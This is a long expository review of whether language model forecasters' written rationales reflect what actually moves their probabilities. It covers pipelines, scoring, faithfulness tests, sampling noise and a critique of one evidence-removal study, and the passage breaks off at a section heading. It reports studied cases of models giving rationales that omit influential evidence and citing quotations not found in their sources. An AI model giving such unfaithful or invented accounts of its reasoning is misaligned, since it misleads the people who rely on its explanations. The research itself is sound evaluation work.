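# Do the written rationales of language model forecasters reflect what drives their probabilities?

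## How a language model forecaster produces a probability and a rationale

A language model forecaster is a language model, alone or inside a larger system, that gives a probability for a future event, such as an election result or a central bank's next decision. Most forecasters also write a rationale, meaning any text that gives reasons for the probability, whether written before or after it. A rationale sometimes describes how the forecaster reached its probability. But a language model can write decent reasons for almost any number, so the text alone does not show whether those reasons affected the forecast.

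*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the investment firm Bridgewater, distinguishes this kind of judgmental forecasting from statistical forecasting. A statistical model can estimate a building's value next year from the prices of similar buildings, but it has no good way to take in a news article reporting that the foundation of the building next door has begun to shift. A person or a language model can read the article and lower the estimate. This ability makes language models useful for forecasting one-off events, but it is hard to see how they get from the evidence to a number because there is no short equation to inspect.

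### From the question to the number

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for these systems, which it calls bots, and publishes the prompt that its own bots use. One binary (Yes or No) question in the spring 2026 tournament was whether Anthropic, an AI company, would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026. Each question has resolution criteria, the rules for deciding the answer afterwards. Here, the criteria would need to specify, for instance, which agency's designation counts and what happens if a court has suspended it. A forecaster that misreads the criteria can estimate the probability of the wrong event even if its reasoning is otherwise good.

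The system then searches for news. Metaculus's bots usually get theirs from a service called AskNews, and their prompt includes many paragraphs of news summary along with the question, its background, the criteria and the date. The model can draw on both the prompt and what it absorbed in training. It can cite an article by name, but it doesn't have to identify what came from training. In Alur and colleagues' system, the model runs the search itself and chooses each query based on the earlier results, so two runs on the same question can end up with quite different evidence.

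The Metaculus prompt has the model write four things before it gives a probability: the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in No and a scenario that ends in Yes. The prompt also reminds the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. A rationale that dwells on the status quo may therefore do so because of the prompt, which a reader of the forecast will not normally see. The model gives its probability on the last line, and this number is the stated probability. Researchers extract it the same way in experiments. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) takes it from a tag at the end of the model's output and averages over completions when there are several.

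The bot repeats this process five times and submits an aggregate. The same model with the same prompt gives different numbers on different runs, which is called sampling noise. Suppose the five runs on the Anthropic question give 70, 78, 80, 84 and 88%. The mean and the median are both 80%, so the bot submits 80%.

Larger systems add steps. Alur and colleagues use ten agents, each of which does its own research and produces a probability and a reasoning trace (the text a model writes before its answer, also called its chain of thought). A supervisor, another language model, reads the traces, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to resolve them. It then gives an updated forecast and rates its confidence that the update goes in the right direction. If that confidence is high, the system uses the updated forecast; otherwise, it uses the average of the ten agents' probabilities.

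The last step is arithmetic. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, staying too close to 50%, and they correct for it with a formula called Platt scaling:

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), with a = √3 ≈ 1.73

This pushes every probability away from 50%. An input of 60% comes out at about 67%, and 80% comes out at about 92%.

### Three texts that go by the name of rationale

A reasoning trace is the best candidate for explaining the probability, because it comes before the number. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so the trace can affect the probability at its end. But the model may lean towards a number as soon as it has read the question, and the trace may then give reasons for a forecast the model has already settled on. Models like GPT-5.1, which powered the best of Metaculus's own bots in spring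 2026, also reason privately before the visible answer starts, so the four items and the rationale in that answer may be a write-up of earlier reasoning. Finally, each trace belongs to one run. In the example above, the trace from the 88% run gives reasons for 88%, but the submitted forecast is 80%.

Commercial forecasters more often show a summary that a model writes after the research is finished. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, reproduces one from the company FutureSearch. Alexander had asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The answer, which took five minutes and cost $8, was 7%. It came with 212 sources and four reasons: the number of different cold viruses, the tight timeline of the project that aims to end colds, low expected uptake of sprays and air cleaning, and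 the lack of any routine count of colds. The summary is good, but the model wrote it after the probability was set, so it could include the reasons that read best and omit something that had mattered more. The four reasons form a chain in which everything has to succeed, but the summary gives no probability for any step, so it could plausibly accompany a forecast of 3% or 12%.

A supervisor works from what the agents wrote, so if a trace leaves out what moved an agent's number, the supervisor cannot recover it. The supervisor also makes errors of its own. When Alur and colleagues had a model read all the forecasts and give a final estimate, the result was less accurate than a plain average, and the traces showed the model giving too much weight to outliers. Even a supervisor that reasons well may be explaining a number the system does not use, because the system uses the average unless the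 supervisor's confidence is high. Platt scaling then changes the forecast after all the text is written. If the agents and the supervisor all settle on 80%, the user gets 92%, and no text explains the extra 12 percentage points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar setup at the company Cassi, in which several models make forecasts and another language model analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

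### Scoring the number

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, and lower scores are better. The Anthropic question resolved Yes, so a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it had resolved No, the same forecast would have scored 0.64. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

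The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If it believes q and reports r, its expected score is q(1 − q) + (r − q)², which is lowest when r = q. For example, if it believes 80%, reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.16. Reporting 60% out of caution gives 0.20, and so does reporting 100%.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities imply, so that about 80% of the events it puts at 80% occur. A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In the spring tournament, 33% of the binary questions resolved Yes, so a bot that answered 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated over the set but would have scored 0.22, only slightly better than a bot that always answered 50%.

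Brier scores also show how much some of the pipeline's steps matter. In Alur and colleagues' system, averaging ten runs lowered the score on one benchmark from 0.1182 to 0.1140, and Platt scaling the average lowered it to 0.1076. Search mattered far more on live questions. On 64 prediction markets that closed during the team's test, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. So the evidence in the prompt affects forecasts in the aggregate, but accuracy scores can't show which article moved which forecast.

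The same scores can be used to train the model. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model forecasts many questions whose answers the trainer knows, and each forecast receives a reward based on the outcome, such as the negative Brier score. Training then makes outputs that received higher rewards more likely. This changes the model's reasoning as well as its probabilities, but the reward depends only on the probability and the outcome. Some developers also reward the reasoning, using a judge that scores it against written criteria.

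### Faithful, plausible, accurate

Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reports what produced the stated probability. Plausibility is how convincing the rationale is to a reader. Accuracy depends only on the stated probability and whether the event happened. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a fluent, sensible rationale is evidence that a model can generate rationales, but not that it has identified the source of a decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a more practical criterion, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs.

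A faithful rationale can contain a bad argument. Alur and colleagues print part of a trace from a test on past events, in which OpenAI's o3 model, with its news cut off at July 21, 2024, forecasts whether César Cielo's world record in the 50-metre freestyle will survive the next month. Because the record had stood for 14 years, the model puts the chance of someone breaking it at about 0.13% a week, or roughly 0.6% over a month. It makes reasonable allowances for the Paris pool and for a mistaken Wikipedia edit, then cuts the forecast from 98% to 97% to hedge against unknowns. No evidence supports that last cut, but the trace is probably an accurate record of it, because the system hedges in the same way across its forecasts and correcting for this improves the scores.

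Some clinical-trial forecasts in *SAE-Audit* (2026) came with rationales that were convincing but looked unfaithful. Two language models read 250 trial protocols, predicted whether each trial would be completed, and supported each prediction with up to five pieces of evidence, presented as verbatim quotations. When the researchers deleted the cited passages and asked again, one of the models, deepseek-v4-flash, returned exactly the same probability for 37% of the protocols. Anyone shown those quotations would have taken them for the basis of the forecast. Some of these forecasts may still have depended on the quoted facts, since a protocol can state a fact twice and models tend to give round numbers. Across this task and a second one on sample size, the researchers could not find between 16 and 19% of the models' quotations in the protocol, so those quotations would not have persuaded a reader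 who checked.

A forecast can also be right for the wrong reason. When researchers test forecasters on past events, they try to block any news from after the forecast date, but some leaks through. Alur and colleagues asked a search service about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi's rating with a cutoff of July 21, 2024, and got back a passage saying that he had passed 2800 that December. A forecaster given this passage can be accurate without any forecasting skill. If it cited the passage, its rationale would also be faithful. One model's seemingly record-setting performance in their tests turned out to be due to such leaks, which affected 57% of the benchmark.

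A model's output varies from run to run, which makes it harder to judge whether a rationale is faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that output from a single run should not count as definitive evidence about faithfulness. It also cites findings that asking a model to explain itself can make its predictions worse, in which case the request for a rationale is one of the things that affects the probability.

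### How good the forecasts are, and why people want reasons

By late 2026 the best language model forecasters were about level with top human professionals on ordinary questions. In the spring tournament, Metaculus compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, its Pros, on 99 questions. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros' for what happened. The bots averaged −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), equivalent to giving 79% to an outcome that the Pros put at 80%. In the second quarter of 2025 they had averaged −20.03, equivalent to roughly 65% against 80%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, puts the summer gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from zero. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the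 spring.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the best specialised systems score 68.8 on the index of ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. The typical superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, scores 68.9. Someone who gave a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't would also score 68.9, so neither the systems nor the superforecasters are close to perfect foresight. The institute warns that its superforecaster predictions date from 2024 and that the comparison relies on an extrapolation.

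Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that language models match superforecasters. The firm, which sells superforecasters' work, has not found parity in its own small sample, and it cites Metaculus's Pros as winning by a large margin. That fits the results of tournaments up to mid-2025 better than those of the two held in 2026. The case for doubt is stronger on unusual questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that language model forecasters still trail superforecasters on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?) and that both humans and models keep underestimating progress in AI.

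Even when the probabilities are this good, people also ask for rationales. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents the probabilities of three commercial forecasters alongside those of experts and Metaculus users, and prints the forecasters' rationales as supplied. Metaculus chooses its Pros partly for a history of explaining their forecasts clearly. Harford points out that much of the value of forecasting comes from getting people to think a problem through, and for that purpose a plausible rationale may be good enough even if it had no part in producing the probability.

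Other uses require more from a rationale. Alexander asked two commercial forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander had hoped for higher numbers, guessed that such systems don't handle this kind of question well, and kept to the earlier view. A rationale could let a reader judge the forecast instead of guessing, by showing which assumption the low number depends on so that the reader can replace it. But this works only if the rationale is faithful. If a reader finds a false claim in the rationale and raises the forecast to correct for it, the forecast will get worse if the number never depended on that claim.

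## How to test whether a rationale reflects what moved the probability

To test whether an article moved a forecast, researchers use evidence removal, which means running the forecaster again without the article. They compare how far the stated probability shifts with how much the rationale changes. If the probability shifts a lot, a faithful rationale should have given the article as a reason, and should change without it. If the probability doesn't shift, the article shouldn't be among the main reasons given. Evidence insertion works the same way, except that researchers add a real or invented item.

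Suppose a forecaster reads three articles and gives an 80% chance that Anthropic is a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026. The articles and figures in this table are made up.

| Article | Named in the rationale? | Forecast without it | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official defends the designation | Yes | 62% | 18 points | Disclosed influence |
| Court calendar with no hearing before May | No | 69% | 11 points | Undisclosed influence |
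| Interview with the company's chief executive | Yes | 80% | 0 points | Citation without influence |

The court calendar is an undisclosed influence, meaning that it moves the stated probability but does not appear in the rationale. So a reader who hears that the court has added an April hearing can't tell that the 80% is out of date. The interview is a citation without influence, meaning that the rationale names it but removing it leaves the stated probability unchanged.

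### What counts as a change in the rationale

The shift in the probability can be calculated by subtraction, but the shift in the text is harder to measure. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, which uses a framework from Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) to apply this test to a forecaster, checks whether the reasoning trace cites the removed article by name or title. It also measures how much the wording changes, by averaging a word-overlap score and a character-sequence score. Both methods can mislead. A search for the title would miss a trace that uses the court calendar's dates without citing the calendar. Changing "no hearing is due before May" to "a hearing is due before May" reverses the argument but barely affects the word overlap.

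Many studies use a language model to judge whether the text acknowledges an influence, and the result depends heavily on the judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) used three methods to classify the reasoning traces from 10,276 cases in which a model had switched its answer to match a misleading hint in the prompt. A search for 38 text patterns found that 74.4% of the traces acknowledged the hint. Adding a panel of three language models to check the traces that the patterns missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 separately judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, and found that it had in 69.7% of the traces.

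Most of the disagreement was about traces that mentioned the hint without clearly relying on it. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the panel method counted 97.3% of traces as faithful and Sonnet counted 53.9%. The choice of method also changed how the models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first of twelve under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet. In the Anthropic example, a background paragraph that lists the court's dates only mentions the calendar, while a sentence arguing that a reversal is unlikely because no hearing is due uses it as a reason. Only the stated reason helps a reader update the forecast, so the stricter standard seems right here, although it relies more on the judge's reading.

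### Describing the process and driving the number

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, distinguish explanatory from causal faithfulness. A rationale has explanatory faithfulness if it describes the process that produced the answer. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the text. A summary written after the forecast can't be causally faithful, because the number already exists, but it can accurately describe how the number was produced. A number can also depend on text that is useless as an explanation. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model could come to use words differently from people, either by accident or because of pressure in training.

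Evidence removal tests explanatory faithfulness by changing the input and letting the model write new reasoning. To test causal dependence, researchers instead change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, describe four such changes from earlier work: cutting the reasoning short, adding a mistake to it, rewording it, and replacing it with dots. With a forecaster, one could change "courts reversed two of ten similar designations" to "eight of ten" in the rationale and check whether the 80% probability falls.

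If the probability doesn't fall when the trace contains a wrong figure, the model may be ignoring the trace, or it may have gone back to the articles and found the right figure. Parcalabescu and Frank object that these tests assume the model needs its written reasoning. If the model can answer a question without written reasoning, an unchanged answer doesn't show that the reasoning misdescribes how the model reached it.

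### Scoring the match

An older test by Atanasova and colleagues (2023) inserts a word into a question and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the word. Siegel and colleagues found that a model can get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole input as its explanation. They also found that the test only checks whether the top answer changes, so it counts a shift from 49% to 51% as an influence but not a shift from 1% to 49%.

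Their replacement, the correlational counterfactual test, asks whether explanations mention influential insertions more often than unimportant ones. For each insertion i, let Iᵢ be the size of the shift in the model's probabilities, and let Mᵢ be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the ordinary correlation between them:

r = Σ(Iᵢ − Ī)(Mᵢ − M̄) / √[Σ(Iᵢ − Ī)² × Σ(Mᵢ − M̄)²]

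The measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that a mention gives no information about influence. The size of a shift is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of every possible answer. For a Yes or No question, this is the size of the change in the probability of Yes, so the measure applies directly to forecasters.

In the table above, the shifts are 0.18, 0.11 and 0, and the mentions are 1, 0 and 1. The correlation is −0.13. The rationale names two of the three articles, including the most important one, but on average the articles it names matter slightly less than the one it omits. If it had named the court calendar instead of the interview, the correlation would have been 0.92. (Three articles are far too few for a real test, which would pool hundreds of cases.)

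The two tests can give opposite results. Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions from three datasets and gave the questions to the Llama 2 models. On common-sense multiple-choice questions, the largest model's explanations left out only 24% of the words that changed its answer, its best result on the old test, but the correlation was 0.08, its worst. This was probably because the explanations repeated much of the question and so mentioned most words whether they mattered or not. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the model left out more of these words, 29%, but the correlation was higher, at 0.41. A commercial forecast that comes with 212 sources could have the same problem. A list that long is unlikely to omit much, but a reader can't tell from it which sources the probability depends on.

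It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from using graded shifts. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the correlation that records only whether the answer flipped. Across the paper's experimental settings, this version accounted for 92% of the variance in the graded scores. So on classification tasks, most of the gain comes from comparing mentions of influential and unimportant words. The case for graded shifts is stronger with forecasters, because a probability has no answer to flip unless researchers choose a threshold such as 50%. An article that lowers a forecast from 97% to 80% makes No nearly seven times as likely without crossing that threshold.

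The 2025 paper also shows that the correlation depends on how many of the tested items matter. If an explanation mentions a share h of the influential items and a share f of the others, and there are k influential items for every other item, the flip-based score is

φ = √k (h − f) / √[(hk + f)((1 − h)k + 1 − f)]

A model that mentions 80% of influential items and 20% of the rest scores 0.60 if half the items are influential. If only 1.4% are, as with Qwen 2.5 72B on one dataset, it scores 0.17, although its explanations distinguish the two kinds of item equally well. A forecaster that reads three well-chosen articles could therefore look more faithful than one that reads thirty from a broad search. Short explanations also score better when influential items are rare, because they mention fewer unimportant ones. To get around these problems, Siegel and colleagues ask for explanations of different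 lengths and measure how well mentions separate influential from unimportant items across all those lengths.

### Predicting the forecaster's other answers

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers to related questions. If the rationale for the 80% forecast says that it depends on the court having no hearing before May, a reader should be able to predict that the forecast will drop if the court schedules one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures this by having other language models predict the answers with and without the explanation:

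normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the observers' accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.25, because it fixes a quarter of their errors. A negative gain means the explanation misled them. All 18 models in that study had positive gains on the yes-or-no tasks. With a forecaster, the observer would have to predict a number, so the natural measure would be how much the rationale reduces the gap between the observer's prediction and the forecaster's actual probability.

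The observer has to make the first prediction without the explanation because many answers are easy to guess without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a similar comparison and keeps the background material fixed while changing the question. For a forecaster, this would mean keeping the same articles and moving the question's deadline from May to August.

The result depends on which related questions the researchers choose. Changing one detail at a time may fail to show how several factors combine, while random edits can produce nonsense. If a question differs too much from the original, the observer needs to know more about the model than the explanation reveals. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives an example from earlier work, in which a model says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains its answer by comparing their weights. The observer must then predict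 whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation could be faithful and still not help, because it doesn't include the weight the model would give for the bill. The study avoids most of these problems by using pairs of real records, such as patient profiles, that differ in at most two features.

The choice of observer also matters. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own unusual behaviour and tested the explanations on five observer models, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. The trained explanations helped weak observers but hurt strong ones. They contained confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour, which were often wrong. A strong observer could apparently do better from the transcript alone, so a gain measured only with weak observers may be little help in judging whether an expert should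 rely on the explanation.

### Sampling noise

When researchers remove an article from the prompt, sampling noise can shift the probability even if the article had no influence. Suppose that single runs have a standard deviation of 0.12 (an illustrative figure), and that researchers average three runs with the article and three without it. Each average has a standard deviation of 0.12/√3 ≈ 0.069, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.069 × √2 ≈ 0.098. If the noise is roughly normal and the article has no effect, the difference will exceed 0.05 in either direction about 61% of the time. Ten runs per prompt would reduce this to 35%, and about 45 would reduce it to 5%.

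Some forecasters are steadier than this. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a language model for a financial forecast three times for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance was between responses, and about 4% was between repeated calls. That much noise can be acceptable for most uses but still too high for this test. If a set of probability forecasts had an overall standard deviation of 0.3, a 4% share of the variance would give repeated runs a standard deviation of 0.06. With three runs on each side, the difference between the two averages would exceed 0.05 by chance about 31% of the time.

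*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* uses three runs per prompt and treats a shift in probability above 0.05 as high-impact. The researchers reran the original prompts through the same pipeline as the edited ones, which guards against differences between pipelines but doesn't remove the noise in an average of three. They also compared the three original traces with one another and counted only changes in the text larger than that normal variation. This control is sensible, but when noise alone shifts the probability by more than 0.05, the text will often stay within its normal variation, and the case counts as undisclosed influence. So even a perfectly faithful forecaster would seem to omit some of its reasons. The articles for one question also share the same original runs, so if those runs happen to give high probabilities, every article on that question can look influential.

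*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), a paper on predicting language models' behaviour, handles noise by running each version of a prompt ten times and keeping only prompts on which the model gives the same answer in at least 70% of the original runs. This makes the measured effects more reliable, but applying the same filter to a forecaster would exclude questions on which the forecaster's answers vary between runs, and a single article may matter most on those questions. A simpler check is to run the unchanged prompt in two batches and count how often their average probabilities differ by more than 0.05.

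A shift in the probability can be larger than sampling noise and still have little to do with what the article reported. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested edits to medical cases against both repeated runs of the same prompt and paraphrases of it. Some edits had effects clearly larger than sampling noise but no different from those of paraphrasing. Removing an article also shortens the prompt and renumbers the other articles, so it would help to compare the removal with rewording the article or swapping it for an irrelevant one of the same length.

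### Testing the tests

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all tests of this kind measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, and that this is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model's answer and explanation could agree even if separate internal processes produced them. Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing the input changes the answer, the model's reasoning does depend on that input. They add that tests of a model's internals can fail too, and cite a method that was meant to detect a model's knowledge but often picked up unrelated features. Their reply works for identifying which article moved a forecast, but it doesn't settle how the article did so. A rationale could name the right article and give the wrong reason why it mattered.

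To test a measure of faithfulness, researchers need explanations that they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates them by altering the facts that a model works from. One version of the model treats Berlin as the capital of France and another treats London as the capital. Both answer No when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that cites Berlin is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. For the first version, a good measure should therefore score the Berlin explanation higher than the London one, which guessing would do half the time.

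The researchers tested seven measures on four tasks with two small models. None was significantly better than guessing on every task with both models. The best, which rewords the start of the reasoning and checks that the answer stays the same, beat guessing in five of eight comparisons. All-or-nothing measures did especially badly, partly because they often gave both explanations the same score and a tie counted as a failure. On one fact-checking task, a test that replaces the reasoning with dots picked the faithful explanation 0.8% of the time when it recorded only changed answers, and 82.4% of the time when it used the change in probability. This supports graded measures, but the researchers wrote most of the explanations, and on the analogy task the models often didn't adopt the altered facts. They also didn't test removing news articles from a forecaster's prompt, so their results are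 a reason for caution about that test but not direct evidence against it.

Other checks also give poor results. On the logic questions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), five tests that edit the reasoning or shuffle the answer options agreed weakly at best with the benchmark's faithfulness labels, scoring between −0.15 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models that differed in faithfulness and measured how much their answers shifted when the reasoning was absent. The more faithful model's answers shifted less, when they should have shifted more.

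Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested whether training a model to do better on one measure also improves its scores on others. Among four measures that edit the reasoning, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other, compared with about 36 expected if the measures were unrelated. Some measures conflicted, though. Training models to respond to planted mistakes lowered their scores on the rewording test in 8 of 12 cases, which makes sense because the mistakes test rewards changing the answer and the rewording test rewards keeping it.

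The gains carried over more reliably when the researchers trained on a different kind of measure, which checks whether the answer changes after the model unlearns the knowledge behind a reasoning step. Scores on the measures that edit the reasoning or trace the influence of the input then improved in 24 of 30 cases on one dataset and 23 of 25 on the other. But agreement between measures doesn't show that they track faithfulness. In one example, a model chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health, but its reasoning was that spas mainly offer beauty treatments and stress relief. After training, its reasoning was that spas provide rest and that rest improves health. The new text supports the answer better, which could raise several scores at once even if it is no closer to how the model chose the answer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold-standard measure. *Enhancing Understanding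 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, adds that even checks against known reasons are tied to particular tasks and ways of constructing the examples.

### Reading a measured rate

If a study finds undisclosed influence in 20% of high-impact removals, the share of the forecaster's rationales that are unfaithful may differ from 20%, because one rationale can omit two influential articles and another can omit none. Nor can we tell from the rate which rationales have omissions. The rate also depends on the cut-off for high impact. Shifts from 50% to 55% and from 94% to 99% both just reach a cut-off of five percentage points, but the first is a modest change of view, while the second raises the odds from about 16 to 1 to 99 to 1.

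Removing articles one at a time can also mislead. If two articles report the same hearing date, removing either may leave the forecast at 80%, while removing both would lower it to 69%. If a rationale cites both, neither citation would seem to have influenced the forecast, although the hearing date supported it. Removing related articles as a group would catch this but require many more runs. Removing articles from the prompt also can't test the influence of what the model learned in training. If the forecaster relies on a memory of how earlier disputes ended, the rationale could omit it and still pass the test.

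A low rate of undisclosed influence might also reflect only good guesses about what ought to matter. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, which is about models that explain human choices, argues that the evidence should rule out the possibility that a model is only writing sensible reasons for a known choice. To check this for a forecaster, one could give a second model the question, the articles and the 80%, and ask it for a rationale. If the second model names the influential articles just as often, the forecaster's rationale may still be useful, but the test gives no evidence that the rationale draws on anything beyond what an informed outsider could infer.

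## Removing evidence: does the rationale change when the forecast does

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a July 2026 paper by Sarfati and colleagues, applies evidence removal to a language model trained for forecasting. When removing one news article moved the stated probability by more than 0.05, the reasoning trace did not measurably change in 23% of cases. This suggests that some articles influence the forecast without showing up in the reasoning. But the measure of textual change is crude, and many of the shifts in probability may be sampling noise, so the true rate could be well above or below 23%.

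### One article at a time

The forecaster was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a fairly small model with about 8 billion parameters. The questions came from the OpenForesight dataset and require a free-text answer of a few words instead of a Yes or No. One question is which stadium will host the second leg of a 2025 Champions League play-off between Rangers and Club Brugge (the answer is the Jan Breydel Stadium). The prompt contains the question, some background, the resolution criteria and usually extracts from up to five news articles. The model reasons, writes an answer and gives a probability that the answer is correct.

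Sarfati and colleagues took 354 questions that came with at least one article. For each article, they built a prompt that left it out and renumbered the remaining articles. They ran every prompt, including the originals, three times and compared the average probabilities. This gave 1,303 pairs of a question and a removed article.

The text score combines word overlap (the share of distinct words that appear in both traces) with the comparison of character sequences, and takes the normal variation between runs as its baseline:

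text change = average similarity among the original traces − average similarity between original and new traces

If the original traces have an average similarity of 0.45 with one another and 0.38 with the new traces, the text change is 0.07. A text change of zero means the new traces differ from the originals no more than the originals differ from one another.

The text changed only slightly more when the probability moved a lot. The rank correlation between the size of the probability shift and the size of the text change was 0.215, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that ranking the removals by either measure gives the same order. The probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 pairs, and the text showed no change in 107 of them.

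Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, ran the experiments on Silico, its automated research platform. Silico worked autonomously with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed and edited the designs, code, findings and text. This is no reason to reject the numbers, but an important figure is missing. The paper expected the shifts in probability in the removal test to stand out from ordinary variation between runs. The results section gives figures for the paper's other two expectations but none for this one.

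### What the text measure picks up

A trace can cite an article and still barely change when the article is removed. Suppose each trace has 300 distinct words and two runs of the original prompt share 186 of them, for a word overlap of 186/414, or 0.45. Both traces include a sentence that relies on the article, but most of its words also appear elsewhere in the trace. If removing the article eliminates only five shared words, the overlap falls to 181/419, or 0.43. Normal variation between runs could easily hide a drop of 0.02, even if that sentence gave the main reason for the forecast.

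So in some of the 107 pairs, the trace may have disclosed the article's influence. The researchers recorded which traces cited the removed article, which would help identify these cases, but the results section doesn't give the count. In another experiment, with invented articles, they had a language model judge whether the trace cited the article.

The measure can also show a change when the argument is the same. When an earlier article is removed, "Article 4" becomes "Article 3", so a trace that cites articles by number will differ from the originals throughout. The model might also make the same argument in a different order, which would lower the similarity of the character sequences.

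Another problem with the cut-off at zero is that if removing an article had no effect on the text, the score would still land above zero about half the time by chance, and the pair would count as changed. The 107 pairs counted as unchanged could therefore be only half of those in which the text didn't respond, which would number about 214, or 47% of the total. Noise also pushes some pairs below zero although the text did respond, so 23% is neither a minimum nor a maximum. It would help to know how often the text counted as unchanged in the other 843 pairs, where the probability moved by 0.05 or less. If that share were also about 23%, an unchanged text would not indicate whether the article had mattered.

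*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) uses a similar word-overlap measure to test which documents influence a model's answers to factual questions. The model always chooses its most likely next word, which removes the randomness between runs. The paper proves that, if the model is confident about each word, any change in the answer after a document is removed reflects a real shift in the model's word probabilities. An unchanged answer doesn't rule out a shift, because the probabilities can move without changing which word is most likely. Eternis-Forecaster chose its words with some randomness, so a change in its text doesn't prove that the removed evidence had influenced it.

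In one worked example, Faizan and Alharthi found that a cited source had only weak influence on the output, while seven uncited sources changed it. This is limited evidence of undisclosed influence, because their method usually sets its threshold at the median influence of the documents in each example, and so labels about half of them influential whatever their actual effect. They switched off removals in their full run of 7,405 questions because of the cost, so we can infer little from the example about how common undisclosed influence is.

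### How many of the shifts are real

The 460 pairs that passed the 0.05 threshold are 35% of the total. With three runs on each side, noise alone would produce that many if single runs of the same prompt had a standard deviation of about 0.066. That isn't a high level of noise for a language model. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) ran a forecaster built on a 7-billion-parameter model twice on each of 500 questions, taking the median of five sampled forecasts each time. The two results differed by 0.06 on average, and 12% of the forecasts switched sides of 50%. Some of this variation probably came from the search and summary steps, which Sarfati and colleagues held fixed, but they averaged only three runs.

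Forecasters that do their own research can vary much more. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a 2026 paper, one system's forecasts of whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" had a standard deviation of 0.20 across five trials, because different searches turned up different evidence. In one trial, the probability fell by 0.37 in a single step after the system had stopped collecting evidence and was finishing its reasoning. Removing an article from a system like this could change its later searches as well as its reasoning. Using a fixed set of articles, as Sarfati and colleagues did, makes the test much cleaner, but it then tests only how the forecaster uses articles it has already received.

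Noise can weaken the measured correlation. If half the variance in each measure were noise, a true correlation of 0.43 would be measured as about 0.215. Noise can also create a correlation when the three original runs happen to follow the same line of argument. Their texts are then unusually similar and their average probability may be unusually high or low, which raises both scores for every article on that question. More runs per prompt would reduce both effects.

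Some evidence suggests that the shifts are more than noise. The paper reports that the output of a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations, moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of the 107 cases. But if the probe was applied to the same runs that produced the probabilities, random variation between those runs could also produce this agreement.

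### Confidence in which answer?

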